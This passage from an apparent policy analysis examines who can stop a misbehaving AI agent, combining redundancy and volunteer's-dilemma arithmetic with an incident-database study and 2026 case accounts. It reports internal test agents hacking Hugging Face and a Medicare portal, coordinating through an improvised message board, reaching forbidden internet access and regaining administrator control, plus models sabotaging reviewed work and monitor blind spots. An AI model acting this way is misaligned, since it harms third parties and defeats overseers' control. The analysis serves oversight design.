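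On these figures, a lone alarm means little if the other three parties have also looked. Exactly one party raises the alarm in 2.6% of dangerous cases and 3.9% of harmless ones. If 1% of reviews involve real danger, a lone alarm lowers the chance of danger to about 0.7%, because three parties that would each have caught most dangers found nothing. If the other three never looked, the same alarm raises the chance to about 45%.

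Any rule that requires agreement is weak when some of the firms can't see the danger. The cloud host may be silent because it sees only a busy server, and the developer because it sees ordinary-looking requests for hinges. If only the marketplace can see the danger, the two-party rule will almost always fail to stop the agent. The firms would need to know what each of them can see before counting silence as a vote to let the agent run.

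Voting also fails when the voters are poor judges. In an early analysis of computers built with three copies of each unit, Lyons noted that the arrangement does not improve reliability when each copy works less than half the time. Three stop holders that each catch 40% of dangers would together catch only 35% if two had to agree, but 78% if any one could act.

The best number of votes to require depends on the organisation's circumstances. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derives the optimal level of consensus for a committee and examines how it changes with those circumstances.

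### Error rates that depend on the rule

All these calculations hold each party's error rates fixed, but Sah and Stiglitz's earlier paper shows that a sensible reviewer would change its standards to suit the rule. In their polyarchy, a reviewer knows that nobody will check its decision to accept a project, and that the other reviewer has already rejected some of the projects it receives. It therefore sets a higher bar than a reviewer in a hierarchy would.

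By the same reasoning, a developer that can stop an agent alone would want stronger evidence before doing so than one that needs a second firm's consent. When any one party can stop the agent, each would therefore make fewer false stops and miss more dangers than the table assumes.

The adjustment can reverse the ranking of the two systems. With fixed error rates, a polyarchy does relatively worse as good projects become rarer. But Sah and Stiglitz worked through an example in which reviewers choose their standards, gains and losses are equal in size, and errors follow a uniform distribution, and the polyarchy did better when good projects were in the minority. For stops, this result would favour letting either party act when dangers are rare, which is the opposite of what the 10,000 reviews suggest. The example depends on its special assumptions and has two reviewers rather than four, but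 it is a good reason not to read the ratio of 150 to one as a prediction of how real firms would behave.

Error rates may also get worse because people leave the work to each other. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that this can make a system with more redundancy less reliable.

### When every stop is needed

So far, each stop has halted the whole agent. Now suppose an attacker has taken control of the furniture maker's agent and is buying goods through four marketplaces, each of which can suspend only its own account. All four must act to end the purchases. If each succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Adding a fifth marketplace lowers it to 33%. For a 99% chance with four marketplaces, each would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

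Acquisition Talk does the same calculation for a process with 100 steps. If each step is 99% reliable, the process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Colgan and colleagues describe a proposal to cut a data centre off from the network, which has the same structure because every carrier has to take part. If ten carriers each complied 80% of the time, the cut would succeed about one time in nine.

If all four parties must agree to stop an agent, one party's mistake has no effect. Partial stops lack this protection because each marketplace can suspend its own account without the others' agreement. The chance that at least one wrongly suspends a harmless agent is therefore still 3.9%, although each mistake interrupts only part of the agent's work.

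A single agent can combine both structures. If it has no fallback model or second copy of its program, any one of the original four stops is enough to prevent future orders on the usual marketplace, and at least one will work 99.84% of the time. Only the marketplace can cancel an order already accepted, and it succeeds at most 80% of the time. Giving more cloud hosts or model developers a stop would improve only the chance of preventing future orders, which is already high.

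### Shared blind spots

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A common-cause failure is one fault or blind spot that disables several safeguards at once. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines it for software as a concurrent failure that results from a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, the link that exposes several components to that cause. If the developer and the cloud host both screen traffic with the same monitoring model, their shared reliance on that model is the coupling mechanism, and the shared cause might be a type of fraud that the model fails to recognise.

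Suppose that a tenth of each party's misses come from a blind spot that all four share. Each party's miss rate of 0.2 then divides into a shared 0.02 and an independent 0.18. The probability that all four miss is roughly 0.02 + 0.18⁴, or 0.021, which is thirteen times the earlier figure of 0.0016 and comes almost entirely from the blind spot. The joint miss rate is about 0.052 with two parties and 0.026 with three, and it never falls below 0.02 however many parties are added.

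The figure of one tenth is plausible for machinery. Jones (2025), in the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, says common causes typically account for one tenth of all failures and concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. This limits Landau's argument, because the geometric gains he describes don't extend to shared failures. An older mathematical result shows that a system of unreliable parts can be made completely reliable, but Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, points out that this requires infinitely many parts and therefore infinite cost.

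For AI stop holders, the share could well be higher than a tenth, because they often depend on the same information. A deployer, a cloud host and a regulator may all learn about a model's risks mainly from the developer, so none of them would check for a danger that the developer overlooked. They may also all rely on the agent program's logs, and a fault in the program could leave the same gap in what each of them sees. Monitoring models from different firms may also share weaknesses if the firms trained them on similar data.

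Two stops can also rely on the same mechanism, in which case they are not independent safeguards. On Amazon Bedrock, a model's developer cannot switch it off without AWS, so an AWS fault that blocked the command would prevent either firm from switching it off.

A shared cause can also produce false stops. If a tenth of each party's false stops come from one source, such as a mistaken warning from the developer, the false-stop rate under the two-party rule rises from 0.06% to about 0.15%. Its missed-stop rate also rises, from 2.7% to about 4%. Agreement between two firms is much weaker evidence if both are repeating what a third firm told them.

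Jones recommends diverse components from different manufacturers, with separate power, control and location. The equivalent for AI agents would be parties that watch different things by different methods. A fifth party as good as the rest would lower the joint miss rate only from 2.1% to 2.0% if it shared their blind spot. A weaker party that caught only half of all dangers, but erred independently of the others, would halve the rate to about 1.05%. A marketplace that flags any order ten times larger than the customer's usual one might fill that role. It would not need to know about the model's risks, and a fault in the agent's logs would not affect it.

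Some safety engineers would put less effort into redundancy. Marais, Dulac and Leveson (2004), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety, behind removing hazards and simplifying the system. The furniture maker could, for example, ask the marketplace to limit its account to 500 hinges a week. The limit would contain the damage even if all four parties missed the mistake, but it would protect only against a kind of error someone had foreseen.

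## Why each party may wait for another

The calculations so far assume that any party that notices a danger will act on it. But a party may hold back because it expects another to act. If the developer suspends the furniture maker's account, it may lose a customer and have to defend the decision. If the marketplace acts first, the developer gets the same result without those risks. When every party reasons this way, the agent can keep running even though they all know somebody should stop it.

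### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game. Each of n parties chooses whether to act or wait, without knowing what the others will choose. Everyone gets a benefit b if at least one party acts, and nothing otherwise. Each party that acts loses a smaller amount c. A party on its own would always act, but in a group, each party would want to act only if nobody else was going to.

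If the parties are identical and can't coordinate, the natural solution is a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Each party waits with the same probability q, and none can do better by changing its behaviour, so acting and waiting must be worth the same. Acting yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b unless all n − 1 others also wait, so it is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Setting the two equal gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the probability that nobody acts, qⁿ, is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

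Suppose the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit. With two parties, each waits 10% of the time, and nobody acts 1% of the time. With four, each waits 46% of the time, and nobody acts 4.6% of the time. A party will sometimes act and sometimes wait only if the chance that all the others wait is exactly c/b, here 10%, however many others there are. Extra parties therefore don't make the rest of the group more dependable, because each waits more often. The party itself also waits more often, so the chance that nobody acts climbs toward 10% as the group grows.

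In this game every party sees the danger, whereas in the earlier calculations each party missed 20% of dangers. The table combines the two models. It assumes that the parties miss dangers independently, that a party that acts loses a tenth of the benefit, and that a party that notices a danger doesn't know whether the others have.

| Number of parties | Danger missed if everyone who notices it acts | Danger missed if parties may wait |
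|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 7.7% |

With two parties, both act whenever they can, because each knows that the other has a one in five chance of missing the danger, which is too high to make waiting worthwhile. With three or more, waiting becomes worthwhile. Four parties then miss more dangers than three would, and almost thirty times as many as the simple arithmetic suggests, though still far fewer than one party alone.

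How much a party loses by acting matters a great deal. If the loss is a hundredth of the benefit instead of a tenth, four parties miss only 0.22% of dangers, close to the 0.16% they would miss if nobody ever waited. Reducing that loss, for example by making each stop easy to reverse, may therefore do more good than adding another party that can stop the agent.

The firms might try to reduce the cost by asking for volunteers through a shared channel and choosing only one to act, which would spare the others the expense. But *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that even under this rule, the chance that nobody volunteers rises with the size of the group.

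### When the parties can watch each other

Weesie (1994) explains in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that parties who can see whether anyone has acted must instead decide how long to wait. Each hopes another will go first, while the delay harms them all.

A simple version with identical parties shows how long a stop might take. Suppose that stopping the agent costs whoever does it $1,000 in staff time and lost business, and that each hour of delay costs every party $100. A single party would stop the agent immediately. When others can also act, waiting another hour is worth $100 to a party only if there is about a 10% chance that someone else will act in that hour and save it the $1,000. If two parties each act at that rate, the first stop comes after five hours on average. With four parties, the 10% chance has to come from the other three combined, so each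 acts only a third as often and the average wait rises to seven and a half hours.

Firms that can stop an AI agent may also wrongly believe that it has already stopped. If the developer refuses the furniture maker's requests and the program switches to another model, the developer sees the traffic stop and may conclude that the problem is over. A cloud host that learns of the refusal may conclude the same. A partial stop can therefore give the other parties a reason to wait while the agent continues to place orders.

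### Unequal costs and a named first responder

The game also has equilibria in which exactly one party acts and the rest wait. In these, the danger always ends and no effort is duplicated, but the parties usually need to coordinate to reach one. Diekmann concluded in his original paper that only a version of the game with free communication has a definite answer to what a rational player should do.

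An obvious difference between the parties might settle who acts without any discussion. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gives the example of three people who see someone drowning when only one of them can swim. The swimmer is the common-sense choice, an example of what the economist Thomas Schelling called a prominent solution. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the people who can't swim would be more likely to jump in than the swimmer, because each party's chance of waiting has to make the others indifferent between acting and waiting, and therefore depends on the others' costs.

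Diekmann tested the two predictions on 328 students at the University of Mannheim and analysed the 301 who showed they understood the game. Each made a single choice on a questionnaire, without contact with the other players. The prize was 100 points, worth ten marks (about six dollars).

| Group size | Player's own cost | Others' costs | Mixed equilibrium: players who wait | Players who did wait |
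|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 16% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 93% |
| 5 | 50 | All 50 | 84% | 72% |
| 5 | 40 | All 50 | 99% | 70% |

In pairs, as common sense suggests, the player with the lower cost usually acted and the other usually left it to them. Unequal pairs therefore depended almost entirely on one player, which didn't always make them more reliable. Based on these figures, nobody would act in about 15% of pairs with equal costs, 4% of pairs with costs of 10 and 50, and 15% of pairs with costs of 20 and 80. In groups of five where one player's cost was slightly lower than the others', that player waited about as often as players in groups with equal costs.

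The furniture maker is probably the party best placed to act, because it can revoke its own credential without breaking a contract or losing a customer. The developer, the cloud host and the marketplace can therefore all reasonably expect it to do so. If they rely on it completely, the whole arrangement has the furniture maker's 20% miss rate. Formally naming it as the first responder would have the same effect unless the others remained responsible as backups. For example, the marketplace could agree to review the agent itself if the furniture maker hasn't responded within an hour, with the other two following at one-hour intervals. If each party checks independently, the joint miss rate returns to 0.16%, but a danger that only the last party notices would continue for three hours.

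### Larger groups and real emergencies

Groups in experiments do somewhat better than the mixed equilibrium predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. They also found that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, although the theory predicts the opposite. They explain this with a model that adds random noise to the players' choices. Some people were also much readier to volunteer than others.

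A larger group is more likely to include someone unusually willing to act. The unilateralist's curse arises the same way, because the most alarmed party decides for everyone. The differences between firms that lead to false stops could therefore also prevent a deadlock in which everyone waits.

In 1968, the psychologists Darley and Latané described a similar pattern among bystanders in emergencies. Each person is less likely to help when more people are present, which they called diffusion of responsibility. Even so, Philpot and colleagues' 2020 study of security-camera footage from several countries, which Perez cites, found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two findings are compatible, because if four people are watching and each independently has only a 44% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so about 90% of the time.

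Street fights are a favourable case, however, because everyone nearby can see that something is wrong. A marketplace looking at a large order for hinges has to work out whether there is an emergency.

### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button beside the escalator until a transit employee did at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

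Waiting for someone else cannot be the whole explanation. Pressing a button takes a second. If the trouble of pressing it is a thousandth of the benefit, the volunteer's dilemma predicts that ten riders deciding at once would all hold back less than once in 2,000 times. Some riders also tried to help, so they had not simply left the problem to others. They had both the capacity and the authority to stop the escalator, but they may not have noticed the button or realized they were allowed to press it.

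The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the authority as saying that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency". *Escalator Safety* (2026), from the neighbouring City of Cambridge, advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator.

On 31 July, the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing. Axios (2026) reported that a bystander pressed the stop button to help free her, and Perez, relying on local news reports, puts the time at about two minutes. The rider went to hospital with a hand injury.

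The campaign may well have helped, but the two cases differed in other ways. In WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the transit authority said that the rider just ahead of the victim pressed the button. That rider was close to both her and the button at the bottom. News of McCluskey's death may also have taught people what to do, even if they never saw the campaign.

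Publicizing a stop button can also encourage misuse. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider. London fines people who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause, which discourages pranks but may also make an honest rider hesitate.

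Firms that can stop an agent face the same trade-off. If the threat of a claim for a wrongful stop raised the cost of acting from 10% to 30% of the benefit, the chance that none of four parties acted would rise from 4.6% to about 20%.

### Sagan's argument about guards

Security guards resemble the firms' on-call staff more than passers-by do, because guards are employed to watch for danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

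Common-mode error is the common-cause failure described earlier. Social shirking means guards leave the work to each other, and overcompensation means people take bigger risks because they feel well protected. The furniture maker might raise its agent's weekly limit from 500 hinges to 5,000 because four firms can now stop the agent. If the chance of a missed stop fell from 20% to 4.6% but the possible loss grew tenfold, the expected loss would more than double.

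Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, one of which was common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism could make a system worse under certain assumptions, but not how often this happens at real plants.

Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, largely agreed with Sagan and suggested other ways a bigger force could perform worse. For example, guards might lose the sense that they are valued members of a team. He cited interviews with guards as some evidence that the effects he described had occurred at American plants. But he also noted, as Sagan acknowledged, that these arguments show only the need to think carefully about the number of guards, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

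Extra parties help most when each is likely to miss dangers, and are most likely to do harm when one party would have been diligent on its own. In the combined model above, four parties that may wait for each other miss 4.6% of dangers, compared with 20% for a single party. But if the furniture maker would miss only 1% when it knew that nobody else was watching, sharing the job with three equally capable firms would make matters worse, because the group would still miss 4.6%.

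### From bystanders to firms

Diekmann's students made one anonymous choice for a few marks, and the riders at Davis station were probably strangers to each other. Firms deal with each other repeatedly, sign contracts and pay people to answer alarms. These differences should reduce waiting, but more within one firm than between several. The cloud host's engineers can check an on-call rota to see which of them must respond, but the rota doesn't cover whether the host or the developer should deal with the furniture maker's agent. The European rules don't rank the developer, host and marketplace either.

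Liability can make a firm either less or more likely to wait. If a firm had to pay damages whenever it knew of a danger and nobody acted, it would have more to lose by waiting. Doubling what each of four parties stands to lose if nobody acts would cut the chance of that happening from 4.6% to about 1.8%. This would work only if someone could prove afterward what each firm knew. If firms are more afraid of being sued by a customer whose agent they wrongly stopped, liability makes waiting more attractive.

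The game also assumes that everyone gains from the stop, which may not be true of firms. Perez notes that a party that profits from a system's continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it. A marketplace that earns commission on every hinge might prefer that no one stop the orders, in which case it isn't waiting for another party to act. Counting such a firm as one of four safeguards is worse than leaving it out if the other three become less vigilant because of it.

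The firm being harmed has the clearest reason to act first. Hugging Face did so in July, four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. But an agent's mistakes often hurt people who can't stop it, such as the applicants the furniture maker's screening agent rejects.

People may fail to act even when they have a clear professional duty to do so. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that found they do this in only about 3% of cases, despite their training and the risk to their own lives. This is evidence about reluctance to stop rather than about waiting for someone else. A firm's on-call engineer could have the same reluctance with no other firm involved.

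In experiments that Perez describes, AI models sabotaged work that people were supposed to check, and they succeeded partly because the reviewers became inattentive and trusting. A reviewer who believes that another firm is also checking has one more reason to pay less attention.

Firms could avoid some of this hesitation by automating their stops. A rule that suspends any account whose order is ten times its usual size takes effect whether or not another firm is watching. But the people who write the rule can still rely on other firms. If the marketplace's engineers believe the developer will catch most errors, they may set the threshold at fifty times the usual order to avoid annoying good customers. The developer's engineers may be making the same assumption about the marketplace.

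## What the incident record shows about who stops AI systems

The volunteer's dilemma explains why parties might leave it to one another to stop an AI system, but not how often they do. Records of past incidents give some idea. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, which is a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Perez used it to find out what, if anything, stopped each system.

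### How the study worked

Perez took the 1,480 incidents in the database as of May 2026, the earliest from 2003. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and applied them to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded every incident independently. They first classified AI as central or incidental to the harm, a step that removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible.

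The two models agreed on 91% of incidents at the first step, 80% on what stopped the system and 60% on feasibility. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. These are modest scores, though kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided the cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so models from rival firms can evidently make the same mistake.

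| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency or executive ordered a halt | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop inside the system worked in real time | 32 | 13% |
| Nothing | 972 | – |

In 80% of incidents, then, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise this to about 86%.

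When an AI system was stopped, an organisation usually stopped it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts. California suspended the driverless-testing permit of the car company Pony.ai in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. Agencies and courts account for 99 of the 241 stops. Few AI laws contain a power to stop anything, and these bodies mostly used older powers over permits, aircraft or personal rights. Private withdrawals and provider cut-offs account for 110 stops, and the parties in the furniture maker's example would fall under these categories.

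A stop is hard to distinguish from a late reaction. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, so the case of a shopping mall that docked its security robots days after one hit a child is coded "no stop". But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, presumably because it interrupted a continuing programme. If only stops that prevented the harm counted, the share of successful stops would be below 20%.

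### Stops that nobody used

For each of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asked what had been missing. In 340, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, no stop was available. In 506 of these, the technical means existed but no one had the legal or institutional authority to use it, and in 126 the technology was missing. He found no case in which stopping would have been impossible even in principle.

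The figure of 506 depends heavily on how the study classifies deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms. The study counts these cases as gaps in the law because it judged that the main thing missing was a legal duty to act. But according to the coding rules, nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and someone who gave that more weight would call many of these gaps technical.

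The pattern for agentic systems is different. Perez counts self-driving cars, patrolling robots and software agents as agentic. The table combines his published counts. He does not list the number of unused stops by type of system, but those counts can be found by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
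| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Agentic systems were halted in 32% of incidents and non-agentic ones in 18%, a difference that persists after controlling for the type of harm. Of the 82 agentic incidents that ran their course, 47 (57%) had a stop available that nobody used, compared with 26% of the non-agentic ones. The other 35 had no stop, and in 30 of them the missing element was technology. Perez concludes that agentic systems often lack the technical capacity for a stop, which is true of those 35 cases. On these numbers, getting someone to use an existing stop would have helped more often than building new ones.

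But these systems are mostly unlike the furniture maker's agent. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Two-thirds of all the agentic incidents involved physical harm. The two models also agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it. Perez found two incidents in which a system resisted a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

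Waiting for someone else to act prevented a stop in at most 340 of the recorded incidents, the unused stops, where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did. The study doesn't count how many parties could have stopped each system, so in some of these incidents there may have been only one party and nobody else to wait for. That party may not have noticed the harm, or may have thought it acceptable. The limit of 340 is also approximate, because the distinction between an unused stop and a missing one was among the hardest to apply. It doesn't include delayed stops, so a firm that waited a month for another to act and then acted itself is counted among the stops.

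Successful stops are also less likely to reach the database. If a marketplace blocked an absurd order for hinges on the first morning, no journalist would write about it. The 80% is therefore a share of reported harms, not the rate at which stops fail. Wrongful stops are probably even rarer in the record, because the database collects harms in which an AI system played a part, and switching off an agent needlessly seldom looks like such a harm.

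### What vendors disclose

Incident records reveal a missing stop mechanism only after something has gone wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) instead recorded what the makers of thirty agents had disclosed about their products. Several autonomous agents had no documented stop mechanism. On some business platforms, the customer's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

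An undocumented stop may still exist, but staff can't use it if they can't find it. With an all-or-nothing stop, the furniture maker would have to halt its applicant-screening agent in order to halt its purchasing agent, which gives the manager a reason to hesitate before stopping either one.

Some newer products allow finer control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, which sells the product, promises that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

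### Hugging Face, July 2026

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are too recent to be in Perez's data, but their timelines are unusually well documented. Both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing internally and had not deployed for customers.

The first incident is the intrusion at Hugging Face, which happened during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report describes when its staff noticed each sign of trouble and what they did. The account of Hugging Face's actions on 13 and 16 July comes from the news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

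| Date | Party | What it noticed, did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI | On-call staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI | Staff took the compromised software store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the store's maker, JFrog, about the flaw |
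| 7 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | It shut the agents out, two days after they broke in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It made the intrusion public without knowing the source; it also informed law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A new alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
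| 20 July | OpenAI | It connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It disclosed the incident publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI | It shut down work on the whole model family, then found and shut down one more version |

The clearest missed chance to stop AI agents came on 27 June. The on-call staff had traced an alert to a particular test and knew that the test's agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route through the network. They looked at the evidence and judged that the test could continue. They evidently weren't waiting for another firm to act, since no other firm knew. In Perez's scheme this would be a stop that was available but unused, and it shows why the 340 can't all be cases of waiting.

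OpenAI only partially stopped the agents on 5 July. It closed the route they had used but left the testing programme in place, and within a day of testing resuming, agents had reached the internet by another route. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the agents had been communicating, although other staff had seen it in May. Giving several teams the power to stop a system is of limited use if one team does not share the warning signs with the others.

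METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the account of who noticed what inside the company rests on OpenAI's own report. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* supports the outline of that account. It cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it.

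Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems on 13 July and usually gets the credit for stopping the attack. However, METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and this may have helped stop the attack by accident. It is unclear how long the attack would have lasted without Hugging Face's response.

Hugging Face also had no means of stopping the agents anywhere else. Its stop protected its own systems, but keys and code from the earlier activity remained at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in another test, running a different internal model, found these and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

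Two other companies might have been able to intervene sooner. From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in a user's account at a firm that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also worked from a customer's program on the servers of Modal, a cloud host. Each firm could presumably have suspended the account or program it hosted. OpenAI's description of the incident does not mention either firm doing so, and each would have seen only unusual activity in a customer's account.

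Four firms thus had part of the activity on their systems, but none knew about all of it. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI, which controlled the agents, didn't know an attack had happened. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, they quickly found a match. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's staff had just found among the agents' files, and its investigation had turned up an OpenAI server name. The companies had been in touch three days earlier, but only as supplier and customer. They made the connection a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

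### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In the other case, nobody appears to have stopped the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. A warning from the Institute might have helped Services Australia, if the Institute had noticed the attempt and known whom to warn.

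According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the breach occurred during the company's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, but the company didn't tell anyone in Australia for another four weeks.

It did so at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September by emailing an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email during a daily check almost 36 hours later. They began validating it on 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*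 (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September, fourteen weeks after the breach.

OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, or of continuing access. The slow notification therefore probably did little direct damage. But if the agent had kept a way in, the only party able to close the portal would have gone twelve weeks without knowing there was a reason to close it.

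Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the choice of address to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. White quotes him in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* as saying that staff were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He conceded that going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate. Rules that require a firm to notify the authorities usually set a deadline and a recipient. Here the recipient mattered almost as much as the delay, because people with the authority to stop a system have no chance to use it if the message goes to an inbox nobody is watching.

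Neither case is a fair sample of how deployed agents behave. OpenAI had removed safeguards that its commercial products have. In later experiments, it found that running its models with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. The cases are better evidence about the people and firms with the power to stop an agent, who would face the same problems noticing trouble and communicating about it if the agent were deployed.

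### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was mistaken, which would have been difficult because the activity was real.

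Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July arrived. If notification and the decision to pause had each taken half an hour, the pause would have come at about 13:03. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents stole a set of access tokens at 14:43 and took full control of one of the underlying machines at 15:59. A pause on that schedule would have come before both events, provided that it covered the right runs.

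OpenAI also had trouble reaching all the runs. In July, it found another version of the model running six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. OpenAI is building tools that can identify and halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. It also plans to specify which teams must respond to an incident and who has the authority to pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

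The most far-reaching plan is infrastructure OpenAI is working on that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. Axios quotes the company's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This would reverse the volunteer's dilemma, because the agent would stop if everyone left the decision to a colleague. It would also cause more false stops, particularly at night, which may be easier to accept for an internal test than for an agent that a customer depends on.

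An automatic stop also works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the problem. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company refined its detection with that incident in mind. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, and that it caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If the monitor had an independent one-in-two chance of catching an attack on each run, it would miss the same attack all ten times only about once in a thousand. Missing half of the attacks every time therefore suggests a blind spot that rerunning the same monitor would not fix.

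Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had also made reporting of data security incidents immediate and was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions. These commitments cover only OpenAI's own agents. They would help OpenAI stop an agent sooner, but would not give Hugging Face, Modal or Services Australia a new way to request a stop.

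## Disputes over who may stop or block an AI system

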